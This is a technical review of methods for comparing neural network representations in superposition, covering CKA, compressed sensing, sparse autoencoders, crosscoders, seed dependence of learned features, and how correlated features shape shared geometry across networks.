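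The earlier two-feature unit made this possible by giving the features opposite signs. Here are two networks that do the same with four features and two linear hidden units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | x₁ − x₂ | x₃ − x₄ |
| Network B | x₃ − x₂ | x₁ − x₄ |

Each unit in network A correlates at 0.5 with both units in network B. But if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, a ReLU readout from either network can recover any of the four features, leaving less than 3% of its variance unexplained. Comparing individual units therefore understates what the networks share in this case.

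### Measures that ignore the choice of axes

Researchers often compare whole layers using measures that don't depend on which neuron is which. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it subtracts the average activations from a layer's activation vectors and takes the inner product of the vectors for every pair of inputs. It then compares the two networks' tables of inner products. Rotating a layer's activation vectors doesn't change their inner products, so the score stays the same.

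The score still depends on how each network mixes its features. Suppose a layer's activations are y = Az, where A has one row for each neuron and one column for each feature. The inner product of the activations for two inputs, with feature values z and z*, is then

(Az)ᵀ(Az*) = zᵀGz*, where G = AᵀA

G is the network's Gram matrix. Its entry for features i and j is the inner product of their directions, so it records how much each pair of features overlaps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* proves that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance and a large number of inputs, linear CKA is approximately

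Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²))

Tr(GₐG_b) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two Gram matrices. The score is therefore the cosine of the angle between the matrices, if we treat each as one long vector. Representational similarity analysis, a similar method popular in neuroscience, has the same limitation.

CKA gives the earlier pair of four-neuron networks a perfect score of 1, even though no neuron in one network has an exact counterpart in the other. In both networks, each feature overlaps with itself by 2, with its partner by 0, and with the other four features by 1, so the Gram matrices are identical.

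It does worse on the networks with two hidden units. In A, x₁ is opposite x₂, but in B it is opposite x₄. Each Gram matrix has four entries of 1 on its diagonal and four entries of −1 off it. The −1 entries are in different places in the two matrices, so only the diagonal entries contribute to the numerator, which is 4. The denominator is 8, so the score is 0.5, and rotating either network cannot improve it. Linear regression does no better, since the best linear prediction of a unit in B from the two units in A explains half of its variance.

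The score can be much lower with more features. Suppose both networks represent the same n features in m neurons, and all the loadings are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Tr(GₐG_b) is the sum of the squared entries of the m × m matrix A_bAₐᵀ. Each entry adds up n products of independent loadings, so its square averages n, and the total averages m²n. For a single network, Tr(G²) averages mn(m + n + 1), which is larger because each neuron also overlaps with itself. Dividing the first average by the second gives

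m / (m + n + 1)

The score is roughly m/n when features far outnumber neurons. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, it is about 0.09. Networks with identical features can therefore score almost as low as networks with no features in common, which would score 0 in this model. Simulations in the same paper, with 1,000 features and 200 random pairs of networks at each setting, agreed closely with the theory.

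### How networks that share less can score higher

Low scores matter less when they still rank pairs of networks correctly, as they do if all the networks have the same number of neurons and features. Suppose each network represents l features and shares a fraction u of them with the other. Only the shared features contribute to the numerator, so the score becomes um/(m + l + 1), which rises with u.

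The order can reverse when the networks differ in size. If they have mₐ and m_b neurons, the same calculation gives

u √( mₐ/(mₐ + l + 1) × m_b/(m_b + l + 1) )

Here are two pairs in which every network represents 1,000 features:

| Shared features | Neurons in A | Neurons in B | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 0.20 |
| 700 | 450 | 450 | 0.22 |

The second pair shares fewer features but scores higher, because its network B is less compressed. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* calls this rank inversion. It appeared in simulations that varied the size of network B by a factor of three and the share of common features from 70% to 100%.

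Rank inversion is mainly a problem for comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models often score as more similar to each other, and the same paper suggests that this may simply be because they compress their features less. This explanation requires the number of features to grow more slowly than the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues assume that it grows at least as fast. If they are right, larger networks with independent random loadings wouldn't score any higher.

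### When the features remain recoverable

When a layer has more features than neurons, many different combinations of feature values produce the same activations. Compressed sensing is the theory of when only one of those combinations is sparse, so that we can recover it exactly. It requires that at most k of the n features are active at once, and that the mixing keeps different sparse inputs apart. The usual way to express the second condition is the restricted isometry property. For some δ below 1, every sufficiently sparse z must satisfy

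(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If two different inputs with k active features each produced the same activations, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero values, and A would map it to zero. The property rules this out if it holds for all vectors with up to 2k non-zero values. Longon and colleagues use a standard theorem that guarantees exact recovery when δ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41). If both networks meet the conditions, we recover the same features from each, up to their order and sign, and comparing them one by one gives a perfect score.

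The six features in shifted pairs fail this test because raising feature 1 and lowering feature 2 by the same amount leaves every activation unchanged. The networks with opposite signs also fail it, because x₁ and x₂ cancel when both are active. We can usually recover their features anyway, since the features are never negative and are rarely active together. So passing the test is sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

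Suitably rescaled random loadings have the property with high probability if the number of neurons is at least a constant times k ln(n/k). With 1,000 features and 8 active at once, k ln(n/k) is about 39. The constant isn't known exactly, but 100 neurons may well be enough, in which case two networks that score 0.09 would both retain all their features. With 64 active features, k ln(n/k) is about 176, and 100 neurons are probably too few, so part of the low score probably reflects a real loss of information.

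The guarantee also assumes that we know A. It doesn't cover features recovered with a sparse autoencoder, which has to estimate A.

### How much the assumptions matter

The theory treats activations as a linear mixture of features, but a ReLU can erase a feature that no other neuron carries, as in the earlier example of x₁ − x₂. Compressed sensing therefore doesn't guarantee that features survive in a layer of ReLU neurons.

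Assuming that features are uncorrelated can change the scores a great deal. If the features are correlated and each has variance 1, the formula for random loadings stays the same, except that an effective number of features replaces n. This number is n² divided by the sum of all the squared correlations, including each feature's correlation of 1 with itself. For 1,000 features that all correlate with one another at 0.1, the effective number is about 91. Two networks with 100 neurons each would then score about 0.52 instead of 0.09.

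The score rises because the features now have a common source of variation, which makes up much of the activity in both networks. The higher score may still be little evidence of whether the networks share any particular feature. But features in real networks often occur together, so the very low scores in the theory are a poor guide to how real networks will score.

Independent random loadings are also a pessimistic assumption. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* describes them as a worst case and notes that networks with similar inductive biases may mix features in related ways. The score can be even lower, though. If one network's only unit is x₁ − x₂, the other's is x₁ + x₂, and both features have equal variance, the units have zero correlation. Still, networks trained on the same data seem more likely to resemble each other than to differ in this systematic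 way.

### Tests with known features

Longon and colleagues checked whether training from different starting points leads to different mixtures. They trained two small networks at each of three sizes (8, 16 and 32 neurons) to reconstruct 64 synthetic features, each active on 10% of inputs. The ReLU acts on the hidden units, unlike in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, so these units are neurons in the usual sense. For each pair, they identified the features that both networks represented well and compared how the two networks' neurons weighted them.

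Almost every neuron's best match had a correlation below 0.5. These correlations are between weights rather than activations, so they directly measure how the neurons mix features. At least for these small networks, separately trained networks do seem to mix features differently, as assumed.

Next, Longon and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 units on each network. Because they knew the true features, they could confirm that the recovered features matched the true ones better than the neurons did. They compared the networks using a score like Li and colleagues' one-to-one pairing, except that a unit can divide its match among several partners when the two sides have different numbers of units.

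With 16 and 32 neurons, the score was much higher for recovered features than for neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the score came close to 1. With 8 neurons, the score was lower for recovered features than for neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common. If so, the lower score may be correct, since a feature that only one network represents has no true counterpart in the other.

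*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* reports a similar test on pairs of models that learned to compress n = 1,024 features and then recover them, with k = 32 or 64 features active at once. Linear regression from one model's compressed activations to the other's became less accurate as compression increased. Regression from the first model's recovered features explained nearly all the variance as long as the number of neurons was above k ln(n/k).

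That result is close to guaranteed, because the training objective was to recover the true features, and the second model's activations are a linear function of those features. In a further test that is more relevant to real networks, sparse autoencoders with access only to the activations restored part of the lost similarity.

### Image classifiers

In full-sized networks, researchers can only check whether sparse autoencoders raise the scores too. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 image classifiers on ImageNet from different random seeds. They then trained sparse autoencoders on an intermediate layer and a deep layer of each network, and compared each pair on 50,000 images.

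In ResNet50, recovered features scored lower than neurons at the intermediate layer but higher at the deep one. In the vision transformer, they scored higher at both layers, with a larger gain at the deep one. Longon and colleagues suggest that deep layers have sparser features and therefore more superposition, and that the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits at ResNet50's intermediate layer. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without a separate measure of how much superposition each layer contains.

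Superposition may not explain the gains in the vision transformer. The "neurons" there are coordinates of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the block. The space of these vectors has no privileged basis. Two networks could each have the same features at right angles to one another, with no superposition, and still have poorly matched coordinates. A sparse autoencoder could then raise the score by undoing a rotation. This objection doesn't apply to ResNet50, where a ReLU acts directly on the coordinates that Longon and colleagues compared, so the gain in its deep layer is better evidence for their view.

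### Predicting neurons and brain activity

Linear regression can recombine features, so we only need to separate the features of the network that supplies the predictors. In the example with two hidden units, regression on A's units explains half of the variance of a unit in B. If we first recover the four features from A with ReLU readouts, regression on them explains about 97%.

Longon and colleagues found that, in both toy networks and image classifiers, features recovered from one network generally predicted another network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting recovered features from recovered features worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the toy networks with 32 neurons. They think this is because the errors of the two autoencoders add up and the extra units make the regression harder. This is a problem for the advice to compare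 features instead of neurons, because the result depends on the measure as well as on what the networks share.

Longon and colleagues also used the recovered features to predict human brain activity in a high-level visual area. They used data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs, for four people who had each seen 10,000 images three times. For the first person, the recovered features improved predictions over the original activations by 13.9% with ResNet50 and by 3.5% with the vision transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns.

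The autoencoders had no access to brain data during training, so they can't have learned to predict it directly. However, better predictions don't show that the brain has the same features, because the autoencoders' nonlinearity and many extra units could help a linear regression for other reasons. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have built new representations instead of separating existing ones. Each measurement also pools the activity of a very large number of brain cells, so the test can't show how individual cells mix features.

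### DINO and CLIP

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* also tests DINO and CLIP, two pretrained image models that were trained differently. It compares 630 pairs of layers, with a prediction in each direction, making 1,260 comparisons. The sparse autoencoders were trained on 40,000 ImageNet images, and the scores come from another 10,000. Recovered features generally gave higher scores than the original activations, as the theory predicts.

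The number of pairs overstates how much of this evidence comes from comparing different models. There are exactly 630 ways to choose two layers out of 36. If 24 of those layers are from CLIP and 12 are from DINO, which fits the description of the experiment, only 288 pairs compare one model with the other. The rest compare two layers of the same model.

The training method also makes the gain hard to interpret. The researchers trained the autoencoders for each pair of layers together, partly to reconstruct one layer's activations from the other's. This trained them directly for the prediction task, with a nonlinear encoder that ordinary linear regression lacks. The autoencoders could therefore have improved the scores even if neither layer was in superposition.

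The paper's abstract extends the finding to language models, but all the experiments it describes on pretrained networks use image models. Longon and colleagues also leave language models to future work.

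## Matching recovered features instead of neurons

To compare networks by their features, researchers first have to recover the features from the activations. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder on each network and then look for pairs of autoencoder units that are active on the same inputs. Another is to train a single model on several networks at once, so that each of its units already has a counterpart in every network. Both methods have found common structure that neuron matching misses. But when a feature seems to be missing from one network, it is often hard to tell whether the network lacks it or the trained model failed to recover it.

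### Pairing the units of separate autoencoders

In the earlier pair of four-neuron networks, no neuron has an exact counterpart. But a good autoencoder trained on each network would have one unit for each of the six features. The two units for feature C would be active on the same inputs, even though C drives neurons 1 and 4 in the first network and neurons 2 and 3 in the second. Researchers therefore pair units by their activations, because separately trained networks have different coordinates and the units' directions can't be compared directly.

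In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two small language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. For each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, they trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 units on the residual stream after that layer. They then found each Pythia unit's highest correlation, across a million tokens, with any unit from any Mamba layer.

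These correlations averaged 0.681, and more than a quarter of the Pythia units had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. When random autoencoders of the same size and sparsity replaced Mamba's, the average stayed below 0.2. Neurons averaged only 0.291, but the comparison with neurons somewhat favors the recovered features, because Mamba has no direct equivalent of a transformer's feed-forward neurons and the autoencoders take their input from a different part of the network.

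The best-matched units mostly responded to something very simple, such as a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Networks receive the identity of each token as input, so these matches are weak evidence that training led both networks to the same features. More abstract units typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Often both units in a pair had the same theme but responded most strongly to different examples. In one pair, the first unit responded to "in" before a place, and the second to "in" before a place or a time. Units with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

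Wang and colleagues also ran two controls, which make their study more informative than the average alone:

| Where they looked for counterparts of Pythia's units | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Autoencoders on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Autoencoders on Mamba | 0.681 |

Retraining the autoencoders on the same network lowers the average from 1 to 0.806. Changing the network's seed lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by another 0.04. Most of the drop therefore occurs without changing the network.

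In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether paired units also have similar geometric relations to one another in both models. For example, if the units for "May" and "June" have similar directions in one model, do their counterparts in the other? They paired units by correlation, then compared the two sets of directions with SVCCA, which finds linear combinations of coordinates that agree across the pairs. Rotating either network's coordinates doesn't change the score.

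For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings of the same units. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between units, gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored under 0.001. Groups of units with related meanings also scored well. In two Pythia models, 24 paired units for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Units for countries were clearly similar between the Pythia models but showed no statistically significant similarity between two Gemma models.

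The score of 0.70 describes the geometry of a selected minority of pairs, not the percentage of features that the models share. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and pairs in which several units had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. The score doesn't show whether the other units have counterparts.

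The Gemma comparison also used only 22,500 tokens, so a unit active on one token in 10,000 would have been active about twice. If two such units are both active on one of the same tokens by chance, their correlation is about 0.5. The keyword filter probably removes many accidental pairs, and Lan and colleagues report that varying the number of tokens did not change the results drastically. Still, the pairing is least reliable for rare features, which networks are most likely to mix.

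### One dictionary for several networks

A crosscoder avoids the pairing step. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to follow features through the layers of one network, but it also works across networks. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations of two networks on the same input. The crosscoder computes one set of unit activities from both and uses it to rebuild both:

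f = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + c)
ĥ₁ = D₁f + d₁
ĥ₂ = D₂f + d₂

Each unit has one activity but two directions, one for each network. Write uᵢ for unit i's direction in network 1 (column i of D₁) and vᵢ for its direction in network 2. Training minimises

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

where the constant λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Unlike in the basic autoencoder, the directions can have any length, so the penalty multiplies each activity by the lengths.

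The lengths show which network uses a unit. If a unit helps to rebuild only network 2, a non-zero uᵢ would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so uᵢ shrinks to zero. The usual summary is

Δᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / max(‖uᵢ‖, ‖vᵢ‖))

Δ is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, 0 if only network 1 uses the unit, and 1 if only network 2 does. If the direction in network 2 is twice as long as the one in network 1, Δ is 0.75. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a unit as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as exclusive if Δ is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Δ exceeds 0.9 only if the direction in network 1 is less than a fifth as long as the one in network 2.

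Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million units on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The units fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. A shared unit has one direction in each model, and the two were almost always similar, but for a few thousand units they were unrelated or even opposed. Most of the exclusive units had no obvious interpretation.

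Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is an easier test than comparing separately trained networks, because the fine-tuned model starts with its base model's features and mixing arrangement. In another preliminary experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models tended to share units, as did the later layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared units with each other more than with the smallest.

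Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a stricter design. At each training step, they pick one network at random, encode its activations alone, and use the result to rebuild the activations of every network:

f = TopK(Eᵢ(hᵢ − bᵢ))
ĥⱼ = Dⱼf for every network j

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, so no sparsity penalty is needed. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors for all the networks. In a crosscoder, information from one network can activate a unit that then helps reconstruct the other. In this method, a unit is useful for all the networks only if the feature can be detected from each one alone.

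The researchers trained a model with 6,144 units on the final layers of three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One network's activations predicted part of the variance in another's, though each network predicted its own activations best. More than a thousand units were active about equally often in all three networks. Many others seemed to be more active in two of the networks than in the third. A few were active only in DINOv2, including some that responded to converging perspective lines and other depth cues.

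A unit can be active equally often in each network without detecting the same thing, so they also counted how often it was active in all three at the same place in the same image. Roughly the 100 most important units coincided in this way 50 to 80% of the time. They concluded that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of that relationship may be automatic, because their measure of importance uses a unit's average activity, and a unit that is active more often has more chances to coincide across networks.

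### Different seeds, different features

The main objection to both methods is that the features they recover depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 units and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

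They paired the units one-to-one to make the pairs' weights as similar as possible. A unit counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the units qualified. For autoencoders with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

After eight more seeds, about 35% of the units were still unmatched. If each new autoencoder had an independent 42% chance of finding any given unit, only about 1% would have been. An autoencoder therefore seems to have some units that reappear in most runs and others that almost never do. The lack of a counterpart in another network is uninformative for the second kind, since these units usually have no counterpart even in a second autoencoder on the same network.

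Many of the unmatched units were hard to interpret, but some had explanations that predicted their activity well, so we can't discard them all as noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder can evidently miss interpretable features, so a comparison between networks could show a difference where there is none.

Larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones, which suggests that having too few units isn't the only problem. Longer training increased the agreement. Larger dictionaries may include rarer features, which would take more data to learn reliably. Paulo and Belrose favour a more radical explanation, that there are different useful ways of dividing up the activations and no single correct list of features. The experiments don't decide between these explanations, but if Paulo and Belrose are right, whether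 two networks share a feature depends partly on which division we choose.

Autoencoders with a penalty on total activity also agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that seeds shared over 90% of units, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and autoencoders with the activity penalty. Wang and colleagues also used this penalty and allowed several units to share a partner, which probably helps explain their relatively high average of 0.806.

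A seed control lets us correct roughly for this instability. Spearman's account of measurement error, which the earlier formula for neurons resembles, corrects an observed correlation by dividing it by the correlation between repeated measurements, here 0.806. If autoencoders on both networks are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between Pythia and Mamba rises from 0.681 to about 0.84, and the correlation between two Pythia seeds rises from 0.725 to 0.90. These figures are approximate because they combine averages over many units, some of which have no real counterpart, but they suggest that the networks are more alike than the uncorrected correlations indicate.

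The same control would help interpret a result from universal autoencoders. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with autoencoders trained separately on each network. Even with a lenient cutoff of 0.5, only 23% of the units matched for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. They conclude that joint training can find concepts that separate training misses. But Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that a second autoencoder trained separately on the same network might also have failed to match most of the first one's units. A baseline of random vectors, which gave no matches, can't rule this out.

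Researchers could reduce the disagreement by training for longer or using fewer units, though a smaller dictionary has less room for rare features. Paulo and Belrose also mention that Marks and colleagues improved TopK autoencoders by training two seeds together and forcing them to align. This may well give better features, but the agreement then results from the training, so it is no longer independent evidence that the features are real. Joint training on several networks has a similar limitation, because it guarantees that units come in pairs, but another seed might give different pairs.

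Another option is to compare only units that recur across several seeds. The conclusions would then apply to fewer features, but a missing counterpart would be stronger evidence that the networks differ. If a unit appears in all nine autoencoders trained on one network and in none of those trained on the other, chance in autoencoder training is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Shared features that look exclusive

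Crosscoders can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which the sparsity penalty can cause this error.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the feature is weaker in one model and the penalty removes it there. Suppose a unit represents a feature with strength 1 in a chat model and 0.3 in its base model, and λ is 0.6. If the unit contributes x towards a strength of s, the relevant part of the loss is (s − x)² + λx. This is lowest at x = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The unit therefore contributes 0.7 in the chat model and zero in the base model, which makes Δ equal to 1, although the actual strengths would give 0.85.

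The second, latent decoupling, can occur even if the feature is equally strong in both models. One unit with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss when its activity is 1. Two separate units, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, also add 2λ and give the same reconstruction. The loss is therefore the same for one shared unit as for two exclusive ones, so only the limited number of units favors sharing.

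Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by checking whether supposedly exclusive units could help explain the other model's activations. They multiplied a unit's activity by its direction in the chat model and found the scaling factor that made the result best fit the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model's activations and divided the first factor by the second. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3, the true relative strength. They also fitted the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error separately to distinguish the two problems. A feature lost to shrinkage remains in the error, while a decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction through other units.

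They applied the test to crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder had 3,176 units that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The researchers also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on how many units can be active across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalise the lengths, and a shared unit counts once towards the limit, while two exclusive units count twice. Most of the apparently exclusive units in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

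The researchers then tested whether these units matter to the chat model's behaviour. They added selected units' contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from those of the unmodified chat model. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK units with the highest Δ, the top half reduced this difference by 50% over the first nine tokens of a response, while the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, units with higher Δ did no better than those with lower Δ.

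BatchTopK is therefore a good remedy for false exclusivity, at least in the small models tested, but other problems remain. Adding all the units reduced the difference over full responses by only 59%, so the crosscoder misses much of what distinguishes the models. It also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders were less stable across seeds than those with a penalty. If the same is true of crosscoders, using BatchTopK to fix false exclusivity could make seed dependence worse.

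The test also needs adapting for separately trained networks. It uses a unit's chat direction to explain the base model's activations, which makes sense only because the two models have nearly the same coordinates. For unrelated networks, researchers would have to estimate a new direction in the second network. Wang and colleagues also warn that crosscoders may classify two units for the same abstract concept as different because each responds most strongly to different examples. For this reason, they could not identify in their own study any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

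### What each method costs

Neuron matching requires no training, and Dravid and colleagues needed about 4 to 192 GPU-hours to compare all layers of each pair of networks. Paulo and Belrose trained each autoencoder on a single layer of a small model, using 800 times as many tokens as one of those comparisons.

Training the universal autoencoder for three image models took about three days on one GPU, or roughly 72 GPU-hours. That is within the range for neuron matching, although the comparison is rough because the GPUs and models differ. The autoencoder also covered only the final layer of each network, and comparing every layer would require many more autoencoders. Wang and colleagues trained 36 for their main comparison of two small models, and more for their controls.

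Features recovered by separate autoencoders still have to be paired across networks. In that study, Pythia had about 295,000 recovered features across its layers and Mamba about 590,000, so a full table of correlations has some 174 billion entries. Pythia-160M has about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, an eighth of its number of recovered features. Pairing features therefore takes more computation than pairing neurons, even without counting the training of the autoencoders.

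The computation needed for training matters less if researchers can reuse the dictionaries. Lan and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders, so they only had to run the models and pair the units. With crosscoders, researchers have to train a new one for each new set of networks. This takes about as much computation as training a separate autoencoder of the same size for each network or layer the crosscoder covers. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss, although it described the whole model with far fewer redundant units.

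Training autoencoders is worth the extra effort mainly for features that no single neuron isolates. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that neuron matching can miss structure that networks spread over several neurons. For a feature like JavaScript that already has a clean neuron in both networks, an autoencoder adds little. Such neurons could instead be used to check autoencoders. If two networks have closely matching JavaScript neurons but only one of their dictionaries contains a JavaScript unit, the other autoencoder probably failed to recover the feature.

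## The view that networks also share their mixtures

Dravid et al. and Longon et al. both assume that separately trained networks mix their minor features in unrelated ways. But when networks are trained on similar data, the same features occur together in their inputs. If co-occurrence influences which features overlap, the networks should share some mixtures, and two neurons could match even if no single feature dominates them.

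### When overlap helps

The features in Elhage and colleagues' basic toy model are independent, so any activity that one feature adds to another's readout is an error. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this added activity can be useful when features tend to occur together. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so a Christmas readout that rises a little whenever December is present will often be closer to the right value.

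A single linear hidden unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and the model reads them back with the same weights it used to store them. Three choices of weights give these total squared errors:

| Weights | Readouts | Error | Error at r = 0 | Error at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | x₁ and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/√2 and 1/√2 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both | 1 − r | 1 | 0.2 |
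| 1/√2 and −1/√2 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2 | 1 + r | 1 | 1.8 |

When the features are uncorrelated, all three choices are equally good, so chance determines which one a network learns. At a correlation of 0.8, the second is far better, so we expect every network to learn either it or the same weights with both signs reversed, which gives identical readouts.

For any number of features, the readout of feature i, before the bias and ReLU, is

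‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ

The sum is the interference. The best linear model with m hidden units keeps the m directions in which the features vary most, called their principal components. If the features vary only within those directions, the interference supplies exactly the part of the signal that the first term leaves out. In the example, this happens at r = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are equal and the readout of x₁ is x₁/2 from the feature itself plus x₂/2 from the other feature.

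Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favors such solutions. Using a ReLU to filter out interference requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. The linear solution needs a total of only m. In the example, the total is 2 for the earlier ReLU solution with weights 1 and −1, and 1 for the second row of the table.

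The two mechanisms can also work together. December can raise the readout for Christmas while a negative bias and the ReLU keep that readout at zero when Christmas is absent.

### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on words from Wikipedia. Each feature was the presence of one of 10,000 common words in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The researchers therefore knew the true features, as in earlier toy models, but these features occurred together as words do in real text.

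In a model with 1,000 hidden units, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. This matches the data, in which January appears more often with February and December than with August. The direction for "Christmas" lay near December's. A linear readout could recover 98% of the variance in the months, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

The model relied even more on context for "Beatles". It barely reconstructed the word when no other words were present, but in real passages it explained over half of the variance in the word's presence. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles".

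The amount of this structure depends on how tightly the model has to compress its features. With 200 hidden units, the directions formed clear clusters of related words. The clusters were weaker with 800 units but returned when training included weight decay. In a smaller test with 12 synthetic features correlated in a cycle, models with fewer than six hidden units reproduced the cycle, while those with six to ten formed opposite pairs, as in the standard toy model. With 12 units, each feature had its own dimension.

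The mechanism also covers only some features. In one test, a word counted as readable if a readout explained at least half of its variance. In a model with 800 hidden units, the 522 most frequent words were linearly readable by this standard, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. Filtering therefore remains important in realistic data.

Even words that the model reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, formed clusters by meaning. A network can apparently place a feature near related ones before it has enough room to represent that feature accurately. If the same happens in large networks, co-occurrence may partly determine how they mix the minor features that Dravid and colleagues, under the independence assumption, treat as randomly mixed.

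Shared structure can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of pairs of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair appeared more than once, so no two cities tended to occur together. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, which a linear readout recovered with an R² of 0.98 for cities not used to fit it. Training another network on the same task would also favor learning a map.

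### How similar the geometry is across seeds

The mechanism predicts that networks with different random seeds should agree more when their training data contain stronger correlations. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in a small classifier. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the classifier must identify the class with the most evidence. The classifier has fewer hidden dimensions than classes, so the directions for different classes must overlap.

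The experiment compared three kinds of input. In the first, the evidence for each class was independent. In the second, classes came in pairs that tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours often occurred together. The experiment used ten models for each combination of size and input, which gives 45 pairs of models per combination.

To compare two models, they calculated the cosine between every pair of class directions in each one, then correlated the two lists of cosines. The score is high if the same classes overlap in both models. These are the averages:

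| Classes | Dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

When inputs are uncorrelated, nothing favors overlap between any particular pair of classes, so independently trained models should score about zero on average. The score of 0.17 suggests that the models had something else in common or that the calculation raises every score. Either way, 0.17 is a better baseline than zero for the other columns.

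Against that baseline, the agreement for paired inputs is modest in the larger models. This makes sense because pairing defines a relation for only 45 of the 4,005 possible pairs among 90 classes, compared with three of 15 among six classes. The ring gives every class a definite relation to every other class, and the agreement for ring inputs is strong at all three sizes.

In this experiment, the networks represented paired classes at right angles, whereas the Wikipedia models often represented words that occur together in similar directions. The difference probably comes from the task. A network has to keep two classes apart to name the larger one when both are active, but it can use related words as evidence when it reconstructs a word. Correlations in the data can therefore make networks agree, but the kind of overlap they produce can vary.

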